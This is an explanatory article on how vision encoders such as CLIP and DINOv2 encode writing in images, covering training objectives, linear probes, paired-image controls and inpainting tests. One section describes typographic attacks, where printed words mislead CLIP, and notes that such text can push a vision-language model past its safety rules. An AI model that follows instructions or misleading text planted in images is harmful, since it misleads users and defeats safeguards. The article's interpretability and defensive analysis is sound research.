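# How vision encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2 represent text in images

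## Vision encoders and what writing adds to an image

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors, lists of numbers that other systems use to classify the image, search for it or describe it. Most widely used encoders are vision transformers, which cut the image into small squares and process them together. Two of the best known are CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images with captions, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on images alone. Neither was designed to read, but photographs often contain shop signs, labels and slogans, and some trace of that writing ends up in the vectors.

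In picture-word interference tests, cognitive scientists ask people to categorise a picture with an unrelated word printed across it, such as a photograph of a cat with the word "goose". *Language-biased image classification* (2022) applies the same set-up to CLIP. What could an encoder record about the word?

### Four kinds of information about text

The vectors might record only that the image contains writing (text presence). They might record which part of the image the writing occupies, such as a band across the cat's chest (text location). They might record the letters g, o, o, s, e in that order (spelling), and they might record that these letters name a large water bird (meaning). Spelling and meaning together make up text content.

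Each of these can occur without the next. A person can often tell at a glance whether a scene contains writing, well before finding a particular piece. Veit, Matera and colleagues (2016) relied on something like this in *COCO-Text*, when they labelled 173,589 regions of text in everyday photographs. They split the work into small separate tasks, partly because a worker might easily see that a scene has no text without searching for it.

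Unreadable text, such as a blurred sign, looks like writing and can be located in an image, but its characters can't be made out. The COCO-Text annotators drew a box around each piece of text they found, marked it as legible or illegible, and transcribed only the legible text. They gave legible text one box per word and illegible text one box per continuous region, such as a sheet of paper, presumably because nobody can tell where illegible words begin and end.

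Spelling can also occur without meaning. Anyone who knows the Latin alphabet can copy out "griv", but it is a pseudoword, a legible string that isn't a word. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, went further and used random strings of letters such as "vfnpcd", which most likely never appeared in the network's training photographs. The Finnish word "hanhi" does have a meaning, "goose", but a reader who knows no Finnish can do no more with it than with "griv". An encoder whose training captions contained little Finnish might be in the same position.

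The order is not strict, because a viewer can sometimes get the meaning of a text without reading its letters. A red octagon with an illegible white smear across it still means "stop" to most drivers because of its shape. Also, anyone who can recover the word "goose" from a vector can conclude that the image contains writing, so text presence may be recoverable from an encoder that does not represent it separately. Showing that information about presence and location can be recovered is therefore not enough to show that either has its own representation.

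### Inside a vision transformer

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applying a network design from language processing to images with as few changes as possible. The network first cuts an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² patches, each P pixels on a side. A 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch consists of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 raw colour values, which the network multiplies by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, called the patch token. The network keeps one token for every patch and updates it layer by layer.

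The original "Base" size has vectors with 768 entries and 12 layers; "Large" has 1,024 entries and 24 layers, and "Huge" has 1,280 entries and 32 layers. A name such as ViT-L/14 gives the size and the patch width, in this case a Large model with patches 14 pixels wide.

A patch's colour values don't show where in the image it came from, so the network adds a position embedding to each patch, a learned vector specific to one slot in the grid. Before training, these embeddings contain no information about the two-dimensional layout. The network has to learn, for example, that in a grid 14 patches wide, patch 15 lies directly below patch 1.

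Along with the patch tokens, the encoder processes a class token, a vector that starts from the same learned value for every image. The class token gathers information from the patches over successive layers, and its final state often serves as a summary of the whole image.

Each layer starts with a dozen or more attention heads working in parallel. For a given token, a head computes a set of weights, summing to one, over all the tokens. It then passes a weighted mix of their contents through a learned matrix and copies the result to the given token. Only attention heads move information between tokens. The word "goose", printed 80 pixels wide, covers five or six 16-pixel patches, and the patch borders cut through some of its letters, so any vector that represents the whole word depends on heads to combine the pieces. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, here a small two-layer network, then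 transforms each token separately.

Neither step overwrites a token. Each one computes a vector, and the network adds it to what the token already holds, so every token is a running sum of contributions. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write out what this implies for CLIP's summary of an image I. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalization, it is

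$$M(I) = P z^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P a^{l} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P m^{l}$$

Here $z^0$ is the starting value of the class token, $a^l$ and $m^l$ are what the attention heads and the MLP block of layer $l$ add to it, and $P$ is the final matrix, which maps the result into the space CLIP shares with captions. Each attention term splits further into one piece for each head and each token that head copies from. If some head moves information about "goose" from the cat's chest to the class token, that contribution is a separate term in the sum, which a researcher can compute, inspect or delete. The formula counts only direct contributions, so it misses the effect an early layer has through later layers, which may be its main effect.

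Some vision transformers also have register tokens, which are extra learned vectors not tied to any patch. They pass through the layers with the other tokens, and the network discards them at the end. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) introduced them in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* after noticing that large networks, when trained long enough, repurpose a few patch tokens from plain background areas. These tokens lose much of the information about their own patch and hold information about the whole image instead. DINOv2 is available with and without registers, and *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) evaluates both versions. Researchers are still discussing what registers do. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), which adds them to networks after training, suggests that their main role may be to hold unusually large values.

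Text is harder to locate in a network without registers, because the token for a patch of blank wall may hold information about a sign at the other end of the photograph. A text signal at a patch token is therefore weak evidence that the text is at that patch.

### What CLIP's training rewards

The architecture allows an encoder to record all four kinds of information, but which ones it records depends heavily on the training objective, the quantity the network is trained to reduce.

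Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in a shared space. Training takes a batch of N pairs at a time (N was 32,768) and adjusts both encoders so that each image vector $u_i$ lies close to the vector $v_i$ of its own caption and far from the other captions in the batch. All vectors have length one, so the product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is the cosine similarity of image i and caption j. The contrastive objective is

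$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand term in the brackets is small when image i is much more similar to its own caption than to the rest of the N captions, and the right-hand term is small when caption i is much more similar to its own image than to the other images. CLIP also learns τ, which controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect these terms.

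Anything in an image that helps the model match it to its caption lowers this loss, and writing is often the best clue. If a batch contains twenty book covers, the artwork narrows down the possible captions and the title identifies the right one. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) collects examples of captions that repeat words visible in the image, including one for a graphic about healthy habits for "swim parents". Training on such captions rewards the encoder for representing the letters themselves, even when they spell a name that appears nowhere else in the data.

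Materzyńska and colleagues propose a different cause of this behavior. Writing on products, signs and labels often appears next to the thing it names, so the word "peas" on a tin and the peas in a bowl beside it both match the same caption. Training therefore rewards similar vectors for the written word and the vegetable, and puts little pressure on the network to separate them. The strength of either effect depends on the training data.

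Radford and colleagues noticed early in CLIP's development that it was learning a primitive ability to read. Older image classifiers had features that responded to the presence of text but were too coarse to identify characters, so developers who needed the words added separate character-recognition software. CLIP's training objective directly rewards encoding the words. It rewards encoding their location much less, because captions seldom mention where the text is and, in the vision-transformer versions of CLIP, the patch tokens affect the loss only through the class token.

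### What DINOv2's training rewards

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 on 142 million images without captions. They also chose the images by visual similarity to existing collections, without using accompanying text. They avoided text partly because a caption only approximates what an image contains, so training on captions may leave out pixel-level detail.

Without captions the training signal has to come from the images themselves. DINOv2 uses self-distillation, in which a network called the student learns to match the output of a teacher, and the teacher is a slowly moving average of the student's own past versions. The two receive different crops of the same photograph. Each passes its class token through a small extra network that gives scores on a set of learned prototypes, and a further step turns the scores into probabilities, $p_s$ for the student and $p_t$ for the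 teacher. The image-level loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\sum p_t \log p_s$$

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A companion loss works on patches. The training procedure hides some patches from the student but not from the teacher, and the student has to predict the teacher's output at each hidden patch i:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} = -\sum_i p_{t,i} \log p_{s,i}$$

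A further term spreads the vectors of a batch apart, so that they don't all bunch together.

The image-level loss rewards the student for representing whatever it can infer about one crop from another. If one crop shows the cat's face and another shows its chest and half of the word, that might include the fact that lettering runs across the picture. The patch loss gives a stronger reason to represent writing. Recording that the squares on either side of a hidden square belong to a line of text, and the text's size and colour, helps the student predict the teacher's output for a hidden square in the middle of a word. Recording the letters helps only to the extent that the teacher's output differs between letters, and the teacher is just an average of earlier students. Neither loss links the string "goose" to geese, except through photographs that happen to show both.

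Based on the training objectives alone, we would expect CLIP to represent the content of text well, and DINOv2 to represent the text's presence and location but much less of its content. This is a guess, since networks often learn things that are hard to predict from their loss functions.

Three other encoders come up repeatedly in this literature. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the masked autoencoder, or MAE, which learns by reconstructing the pixels of an image after about three quarters of its patches are removed. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) trains on captions as CLIP does, but it classifies each image-text pair separately as matching or not, and it adds caption writing, self-distillation and masked prediction. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2026) scales the caption-free approach up to 7 billion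 parameters and adds Gram anchoring, which stops the patch-level features from degrading over long training.

### Typographic attacks, and why the question matters

In a typographic attack, someone adds misleading text to an image, which changes what a model identifies in it. Writing "goose" across the picture of the cat is a typographic attack if the model then identifies the cat as a goose.

The idea of attacking CLIP with text came out of the work behind Goh, Olah and colleagues' *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), a study of units inside CLIP, some of which respond both to a thing and to its written name. According to the article's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. After it became clear that CLIP was using text to classify images, Radford suggested researching attacks that use text. OpenAI called them typographic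 attacks when it announced the work that March, and said they require "no more technology than pen and paper". In the best-known example, described by the news site The Decoder, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten note saying "iPod".

People use CLIP as a classifier by writing one caption per category, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a goose", and choosing the caption whose vector is most similar to the image's. Printing the word "goose" on a photo of a cat raises the image's similarity to the goose caption, and if the increase is large enough, the answer changes from cat to goose. With only those two captions, the classifier can't return "a cat with the word goose on it". A wrong answer shows that text content reached the final vector and outweighed the animal, but the vector may still contain information about the cat. The error also doesn't show whether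 the encoder records where the word is.

Many other systems now use CLIP encoders. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) mentions image search, image generators, content moderation, medicine and vision-language models, which pass an encoder's output to a language model. In these settings, text added to an image can cause a wrong label, trigger harmful output or get a model past its safety rules.

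However, developers need different things from an encoder. Software that processes invoices is useless without the words, while a classifier of skin lesions has little use for writing beside the lesion. A moderation tool might need to detect that text has been pasted across an image without being influenced by what the text says. Whether an existing encoder can support such a tool depends on whether its representations of the text's presence and location remain after information about what the text says is removed.

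Researchers who interpret these models face the same distinctions when they name what they find. If a unit is active for street signs, book covers and T-shirts with slogans, it might be tracking the presence of writing, letter-like strokes, English words, or the flat rectangular objects that people tend to print on. The obvious label, "text", doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, which imply different responses to a blank sign, a blurred one and a page of Finnish.

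## How to test an encoder for text: probes, paired images and controls

A researcher who reports that an encoder has a "text feature" may be making any of three claims. If the property is text presence, the first claim is that a simple classifier can tell from the encoder's vector for a new image whether the image contains writing (decodability). The second is that some unit or direction takes high values for writing and low values for everything else, including things that resemble writing (selective response). The third is that the network relies on the information, so that altering it inside the network changes the output (use).

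Decodability, selective response and use each need different evidence. To show decodability, the researcher needs a classifier, labelled images to train it on, and new images to test it on. To show selective response, the researcher needs a harder set of images that also includes blank signs, barcodes and brickwork. To show use, the researcher has to change the unit or direction while the network runs, see whether the output changes as predicted, and check that an equally large change somewhere else doesn't have the same effect.

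One claim can be true of an encoder while the others are false. For example, it might have one direction for thin strokes, another for evenly spaced marks and a third for flat pale surfaces. A classifier that adds up the three will find most signs, although each direction also responds to fences, piano keys or tiled floors. A unit might also respond only to writing, even though no later layer uses its output.

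### Linear probes

The usual test of decodability is a linear probe. The researcher freezes the encoder, runs labelled images through it and collects a vector **z** for each, often the final class token. The probe turns that vector into a single score and then into a probability that the image contains text:

$$s = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + b, \qquad p = \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here **w** is a list of weights, one for each entry of **z**, and b is a constant. Training adjusts only **w** and b. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, write the standard loss as

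$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{w}, b) = -\frac{1}{N^{+}}\sum_{\mathbf{z}^{+}}\log\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{+}+b) - \frac{1}{N^{-}}\sum_{\mathbf{z}^{-}}\log\left(1-\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{-}+b)\right)$$

where the first sum runs over the N⁺ images with the property and the second over the N⁻ images without it. The loss is small when the probe gives high probabilities to images with text and low ones to images without. The direction of **w** then serves as a candidate "text direction" in the encoder's space.

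High accuracy on the training images is only weak evidence that a probe will work on new ones. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes for 148 kinds of object on ResNet50, an older type of image network, using 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. The vectors had far more entries than there were images, so a plane could separate almost any two groups of them. Every probe classified its training images perfectly, but average accuracy on new images was 81%, where guessing gives 50%.

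Researchers often report AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with text scores higher than a randomly chosen image without. If two images with text score 3 and 1, and two without score 2 and 0, the image with text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (3 against 2, 3 against 0, and 1 against 0), so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on the score cut-off for answering "yes" or on how common text is. If 5% of the test images contain text, a probe that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 95% but an AUC of 0.5.

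A probe result applies only to the distinction its labels make. In the work on typographic attacks described above, Hufe and colleagues printed a wrong class name at a random place on each photograph. They then trained two sets of probes on CLIP's class token at each layer, one to predict the object and the other to predict the printed name. The probes for the name passed 99% accuracy at the final layer of every model. But every image had a name printed on it, so these probes could not learn to detect whether text was present. They also only had to distinguish names from a fixed list, which a probe might do from overall word shape, without information about spelling.

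### What a probe may learn instead

Printing words on text-free photographs is an easy way to make training data, since nobody has to label the images by hand. But the photographs with added words then differ from those without in ways that have little to do with writing. The lettering may always be in the same font, or in a pure red that hardly occurs in photographs. Its edges are crisp, while the photograph behind it is slightly blurred and compressed, and many overlays come with a rectangular backing panel. A probe that had learned to detect hard-edged patches of pure red would do very well on such images and fail on a carved wooden shop sign. Testing on held-out images of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same shortcut works on them.

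Real photographs also contain clues that a probe can use instead of the text, such as the street around a sign or the book cover around a title. To test how well a probe can do with such clues, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues first trained an ordinary probe to detect a concept such as horses. They ran it on images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly flagged. Then they trained a second probe to separate these false alarms from other images without horses. Its training set contained no images labelled as horses. On the original test, probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones.

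The two directions were also alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which are found in the same room. So much of what the ordinary probes had learned was probably context. The probe for cars seemed to respond to roads and vegetation, and probes for buildings often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps to detect sky. These results concern objects in one network, but the method isn't specific to objects, so it would be worth collecting a text probe's false alarms to check whether it also relies on context.

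Repeating the training does little to rule out shortcuts. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports ten probes for every setting, whose accuracies differed very little (a standard deviation of 0.02 on average), but all ten had access to the same shortcuts. The paper therefore adds separate experiments to check that the probes had learned the concept and not the statistics of one dataset. For text, the most informative check is probably to change the source of the images, by training on printed overlays and testing on photographs of real signs, or at least on fonts and colours absent from the training images.

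Memorisation is another way for a probe to succeed. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which the researcher replaces the true labels with random ones and trains the probe again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the resulting score as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

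Despite its name, this score measures decodability, not whether a unit responds selectively. It can show that a high probe accuracy is misleading. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports probes on language models for the task of naming an object's colour. On one model, the probe had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82% of the time. With the control labels the figure was 88%, so the 82% was not evidence that the vectors contained colour information.

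Control tasks need some care when the inputs are images. If every image gets its own random label, no probe can do better than chance on new images, so the check is uninformative. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of probing in language research, notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. For text in images, a workable version might give each word a random label and test the probe on the same words in new photographs. High accuracy would show that the probe can memorise individual words. A control task still wouldn't expose a presence probe that had learned to detect pasted edges, because those edges correlate with the true labels.

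The complexity of the probe also matters. Belinkov reports that linear probes tend to do much better than non-linear ones on Hewitt and Liang's score, which is a reason to prefer them. Others argue that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information the vectors contain. Both positions are reasonable, since a linear probe is better for testing whether information is easy to extract, while a more powerful one is better for testing whether it is present at all.

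### Difference directions from paired images

A matched control deals with shortcuts in the images themselves. The researcher makes two versions of the same picture that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the property under study, and subtracts one vector from the other. Anything the two pictures share, such as the street in the background, mostly drops out. The simplest unpaired method subtracts the average vector of images without text from the average vector of images with text, so the result includes everything else that distinguishes the two groups, such as streets and book covers.

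In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) used this approach on a large scale to test whether encoders place related words near each other. Their procedure is also useful for thinking about presence. They started with 96 photographs that a text detector and a manual check had found free of writing, and printed each of 1,481 words and names and 80 pseudowords on every photograph. They combined six fonts with four vertical positions to make 24 settings, which also varied in size, colour and backing, and used each setting on four photographs. Every word on a given photograph had the same setting, so "cat" was never compared with "dog" in a different font.

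The control picture has the same background, colour and panel, but scrambled texture fills the box where the word was. To make this texture, Gjølbye and colleagues started with the mask that records how much ink covers each pixel. They applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites the mask as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). Letter strokes appear where the crests of many waves line up, so replacing the phases with random ones and converting back removes the letters but keeps a similar mixture of coarse and fine detail. The researchers then rescaled the result to match the original mask's average and spread.

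Let $x_s$ be photograph s, $x_s \oplus w$ the same photograph with the word w printed on it, $x_s \oplus \tilde{w}_s$ its scrambled control, and f the encoder. The average difference for one word is

$$\hat{\tau}_w = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{s=1}^{96}\left[f(x_s\oplus w) - f(x_s\oplus\tilde{w}_s)\right]$$

and the final word direction subtracts $\bar{\tau}$, the average over the whole vocabulary V of 1,561 words, names and pseudowords:

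$$\bar{\tau} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v}\hat{\tau}_v, \qquad \tau_w = \hat{\tau}_w - \bar{\tau}$$

Subtracting the control removes most of the photograph's contribution and the effect of having any patch of that size and colour in that place. Averaging over 96 photographs weakens whatever depends on one font, position or background. Finally, centring removes whatever all the words have in common.

The control isn't perfect. Gjølbye and colleagues note that converting the waves back into a usable mask can change the amplitudes and the total amount of ink, so the two pictures may still differ in visual form. Even with perfect amplitudes, scrambling destroys strokes along with letters, so a difference between the two pictures might reflect clean strokes of any kind, and a musical note or an arrow might produce much of it. The subtraction could also remove part of the signal for text presence, if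 the encoder treats the scrambled patch as blurred writing.

Gjølbye and colleagues also report reaching the same qualitative conclusions about word meaning when they leave out the control and average the word images. Judging by the formulas, this is probably because all the words appear on the same 96 photographs, so the photographs' average contribution is the same for every word and centring would remove it anyway. The control matters much more in a study of text presence, because without it the part that all the words share is just the average vector of a photograph with something printed on it.

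### A worked example

Suppose an encoder's vectors had only two entries, and that the vocabulary consisted of "cat" and "dog". After subtracting the controls and averaging over photographs, the researcher has

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{cat}} = (0.8,\ 0.6), \qquad \hat{\tau}_{\text{dog}} = (0.8,\ -0.6)$$

The average of the two is (0.8, 0). Subtracting it leaves

$$\tau_{\text{cat}} = (0,\ 0.6), \qquad \tau_{\text{dog}} = (0,\ -0.6)$$

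Printing either word moves the encoder's vector by 0.8 along the first axis, compared with a scrambled patch. That is what the lettering has in common, whichever word it spells. The second axis tells the words apart, so it carries content. (With a vocabulary of two, centring always leaves exactly opposite vectors, so their opposition says nothing about cats and dogs. With 1,561 entries this is no longer a problem.)

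Centring removes the shared part. That makes sense in a study of word meaning, since a large component common to every word would make them all look similar. But the shared part, (0.8, 0) in the example, is also a natural candidate for a presence direction, because it is how the vector changes when intact lettering appears, averaged over the different words. This is an inference from the arithmetic. Gjølbye and colleagues don't present the discarded average as a representation of text presence.

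They do report how large it is. In the example, each word's vector has a squared length of 0.8² + 0.6² = 1 and the shared part has a squared length of 0.8² = 0.64, so it accounts for 64% of the total. In general the share is

$$\frac{\|\bar{\tau}\|^2}{\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v}\|\hat{\tau}_v\|^2}$$

The median share across the fourteen models in the study was 88%. The share ranged from 27% in CLIP's Base model to 93% in DINOv2-G, the largest DINOv2 model. So in most of these encoders, printing a word on a photograph has much the same effect whatever the word is.

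The share is a ratio, so CLIP's low figure may only mean that different words move its vector in very different ways, not that it registers the presence of text weakly. A network can also reach a share of at least 27% without having learned anything about text, because that was the lowest share among the fourteen models, and one of them was a vision transformer with random weights. Even a random network will respond to the pixel differences between clean strokes and scrambled texture.

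To test whether the shared part marks text, a researcher would have to score new images by how far their vectors lie along it. The images would need to include photographs of real signs with text, as well as arrows, barcodes and blank signs. An AUC near 1 for separating signs with text from blank signs would be much better evidence than the size of the shared part.

### The untrained network as a baseline

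Random weights can also provide a baseline for the entire test. The researcher runs it on the same architecture with its starting weights and uses the result as the score to beat. Belinkov describes several language studies in which probes recovered a considerable amount of information even from random features. The baseline is often well above chance because an untrained encoder still passes on a jumbled version of its input, and images with similar pixels usually get similar vectors.

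One of Gjølbye and colleagues' tests shows that chance can be a misleading baseline. For 150 words such as "torch", they ranked the other 1,560 vocabulary items by the similarity of their directions and checked whether a word one letter away, such as "touch", was among the top ten. Chance is 0.6%, but the untrained network scored 33%, and DINOv2-G, at 37%, was not clearly better. In 135 of the 150 pairs, one letter simply replaces another, so the remaining letters stay in roughly the same place and most of the ink is identical. An encoder could therefore score fifty times better than chance without having learned any spelling.

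Comparing a trained encoder with a random one is not enough to show that a probe for text presence detects text itself. The trained encoder better represents nearly everything in an image, including fonts, colours and hard edges, so the probe could do far better on it just by detecting the pasted edge of an overlay. Ruling that out requires different images.

### Taking text out of real photographs

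Inpainting removes text from a photograph, the reverse of an overlay. The researcher masks the writing and has an image-editing model fill the masked area with plausible background. The picture with text keeps its real fonts, lighting and perspective, so only the picture without text is artificial.

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, applied this method to vision-language models, using first-person photographs that show signs, labels and screens. They enlarged each text box by 10% before inpainting it, so that no parts of letters remained. At each layer, they subtracted the vectors for the inpainted picture from those for the original, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences varied most. In Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction accounted for up to 72.9% of this variation. Deleting the main directions at one layer lowered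 the model's accuracy at reading text by as much as 69.6 percentage points.

To test whether any damage to the picture would have produced such a direction, Steinberg and Gal inpainted boxes that contained no text, matching them to the text boxes in number, size and shape.

| How they changed the pictures | Variation along the main direction | Change in reading accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LaMa, an inpainting model | 72.9% | −69.6 |
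| SDXL, an inpainting model | 71.2% | −67.8 |
| Simple blur over the text | 68.4% | −64.2 |
| Inpainting boxes without text | 12.3% | −0.1 |

The last row is strong evidence that the direction comes from the text and not from inpainting in general. Blurring the text instead of removing it gave directions that disrupted reading almost as well. If the blur was mild enough that a sign still looked like it had writing on it, the two pictures differed mostly in legibility, and the main direction may have more to do with readable content than with the presence of text.

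These measurements come from the language model that receives the encoder's output, not from the vision encoder. They show that the language model relies on some such direction, which the encoder may or may not represent in the same form. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* applies inpainting to CLIP's own inputs. As a control, it removes regions at positions where other images have text, which is sensible because text tends to appear in particular parts of an image.

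The main weakness of inpainting is that the repair can introduce faults of its own. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) links faults in inpainted images to changes inside frozen vision encoders, even though the images can look fine to a person. These changes are concentrated in particular parts of the image, which is a problem for studies of text location because the repair sits where the text was. Inpainting boxes without text is a good check, but a patch of sky is easier to fill convincingly than a label on a crowded shelf, so the repairs may not be of equal quality. Steinberg and Gal also warn that inpainting is less reliable on dense documents, where the text can't be removed without disturbing the layout.

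Overlays leave traces of editing in the picture with text, while inpainting leaves them in the picture without text. If a direction learned from overlays also separates original photographs from inpainted ones, it is therefore unlikely to depend on either kind of trace. This test takes little extra work once both sets of images exist.

### From decoding to selective response and use

A direction that passes all these tests may still respond to things other than text. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) show this problem with a different concept in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. Using sparse autoencoders, which re-express a vector as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary, they found an entry in CLIP that responded to Brazilian scenes and symbols. They also found a DINOv2 entry that was active on the same pictures, but the images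 that activated it most in a large collection were of lamps. If they had checked only the pictures of Brazil, they would have credited DINOv2 with a Brazil feature. A "text" unit needs the same search, and preferably a set of near misses as well.

Belinkov's review describes two language studies that tested whether a model uses the information a probe can decode. In one, researchers used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's vectors, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects, which suggests that it was using the information. In the other, researchers removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's vectors and found that some easily decoded properties mattered little for the model's predictions. Being able to decode a property is therefore a reason to test whether the model uses it, but doesn't show that it does.

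A mild intervention tests which way the output would move if the vector shifted slightly along a direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried this with a direction for "dog", and the shift raised the predicted probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time. A rate of about 50% would suggest that the direction was irrelevant. Larger interventions delete a direction or switch off a component. After running their probes, Hufe and colleagues identified attention heads that attend to the printed word and switched them off.

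A typical problem with deletion is that it can damage the network in general. In InternVL3.5-4B, one of the models that Steinberg and Gal tested, removing a single direction at an early layer cut reading accuracy by 68 points. It also cut the score on a spatial reasoning test that involves no reading from 69% to 25%. If they had measured only reading, the direction would have seemed specific to text.

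| Method | What it can show | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, tested on new images | Text presence, location or content is decodable | Learns the font, colour, pasted edges or typical surroundings of text |
| Control task with random labels | How much of a probe's accuracy could be memorisation | Misses shortcuts that go with the true labels |
| Untrained network | How much of a score comes from the pixels and architecture alone | Misses shortcuts that training makes easier to read |
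| Word images minus phase-scrambled controls | How intact lettering moves the vector; after centring, how words differ | Clean strokes may count as text, and the scrambled patch may itself look like text |
| Original photographs minus inpainted ones | What real writing adds to a natural image | Traces of the repair sit where the text was |
| Search for strong responses, plus near misses | Whether a unit or direction responds selectively | The image set lacks the thing the unit really responds to |
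| Changing or deleting a direction or component | Whether the network uses the information | General damage looks like a specific effect |

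## Presence: whether the encoder registers that an image contains text

A test of text presence needs images without writing, and Hufe and colleagues' probes for printed names were given none. The result depends heavily on which images the researcher chooses. For example, an encoder can distinguish street signs with writing from meadows by the metal pole, but distinguishing them from blank street signs is much harder.

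Strictly defined, a presence feature is a quantity inside the encoder that is high for images that contain writing, whatever the words, font, script or position, and low for images that don't, including images of stripes, grids and foliage. This definition excludes a unit that responds to English words but not to Arabic ones, as well as a unit that responds to any row of dark strokes.

Let r(x) be the value of the feature for image x, let a be one kind of writing, such as Arabic handwriting, and let b be one kind of image without writing, such as picket fences. The relevant score is

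$$\text{AUC}_{a,b} = P\left(r(x_a) > r(x_b)\right)$$

and it should be close to 1 for every combination of a and b. An average over all images can hide a serious failure. Suppose that 5% of the images without writing are barcodes, and that a feature scores every barcode above every image with text but makes no other mistakes. Its overall AUC is 0.95, although its AUC for barcodes is 0.

### Watermarks, clocks, barcodes and distant pages

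Watermarks are text, but they are often faint and tend to appear on stock photographs, which have a distinctive look, so the fair comparison is the same photograph without the watermark. Many clock faces contain characters in the form of numerals, so a unit that responds to clocks in general will look like a text unit until someone also tests it on clocks with plain tick marks.

A barcode encodes digits, but people can't read them from the bars, so the bars alone don't count as writing. Many barcodes have the digits printed underneath, so a careful tester would crop out those digits.

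A page seen from afar is the hardest case. It contains writing even if nobody can make out a letter, and the COCO-Text annotators would have boxed it as illegible text. But from far enough away, the lines of print become grey stripes, and a crop of the page may be identical to a crop of a striped shirt. An encoder can't tell identical crops apart, so it would need to see the surroundings, such as a desk under the page. Photographing the page and the shirt at several distances to find where the feature stops separating them is probably more useful than looking for a single yes or no.

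### Attention to patches in one CLIP head

An appendix to Hufe and colleagues' paper contains a fairly direct test of presence in CLIP. It concerns one attention head in the Base model of OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. When this head updates the class token, it gives a weight $a_0$ to the class token itself and weights $a_1$ to $a_T$ to the T patches. The weights sum to one, so the total weight on the patches is

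$$A = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t = 1 - a_0$$

(Hufe and colleagues write this total as a norm, but their formulas imply a plain sum.)

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it has to put weight somewhere even when no patch contains anything it responds to. Heads often put it on one default token, which researchers call an attention sink. Hufe and colleagues suggest that the class token may be the sink here. The head would then attend mostly to the class token and copy little from the patches unless the image contained text, in which case more of the weight would move to the patches.

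An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. A head gives each token a score s, and the token's weight is proportional to $e^{s}$. Suppose the class token scores 6 and each of 196 plain patches scores 0. The patches together get 196/(196 + e⁶), or 33%, of the weight. If text raises the scores of five patches to 5, the share for all 196 patches rises to 70%. If the text covers only one patch, the share rises to 46%. Such a signal grows with the amount of text, so a small watermark could be hard to distinguish from no text.

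Hufe and colleagues chose head 5 of layer 6, about halfway through the network, because it had the model's highest Typographic Attention Score, which measures how much of a head's patch attention falls on text. They computed the head's total attention to patches for photographs in ImageNet-100, which covers 100 categories, and for copies with a wrong category name printed on each. The total was generally higher for the photographs with printed names, and it distinguished the two sets with an AUC of 0.887.

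The distribution of the values is more informative than the AUC. The values had a single peak for the photographs with printed names, but two peaks for the ordinary photographs. Hufe and colleagues looked through the ordinary photographs in the higher peak and found incidental text, such as watermarks and copyright tags. So the head also seems to respond to text that was already in the photographs.

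### Why 0.887 is better evidence than 1.0

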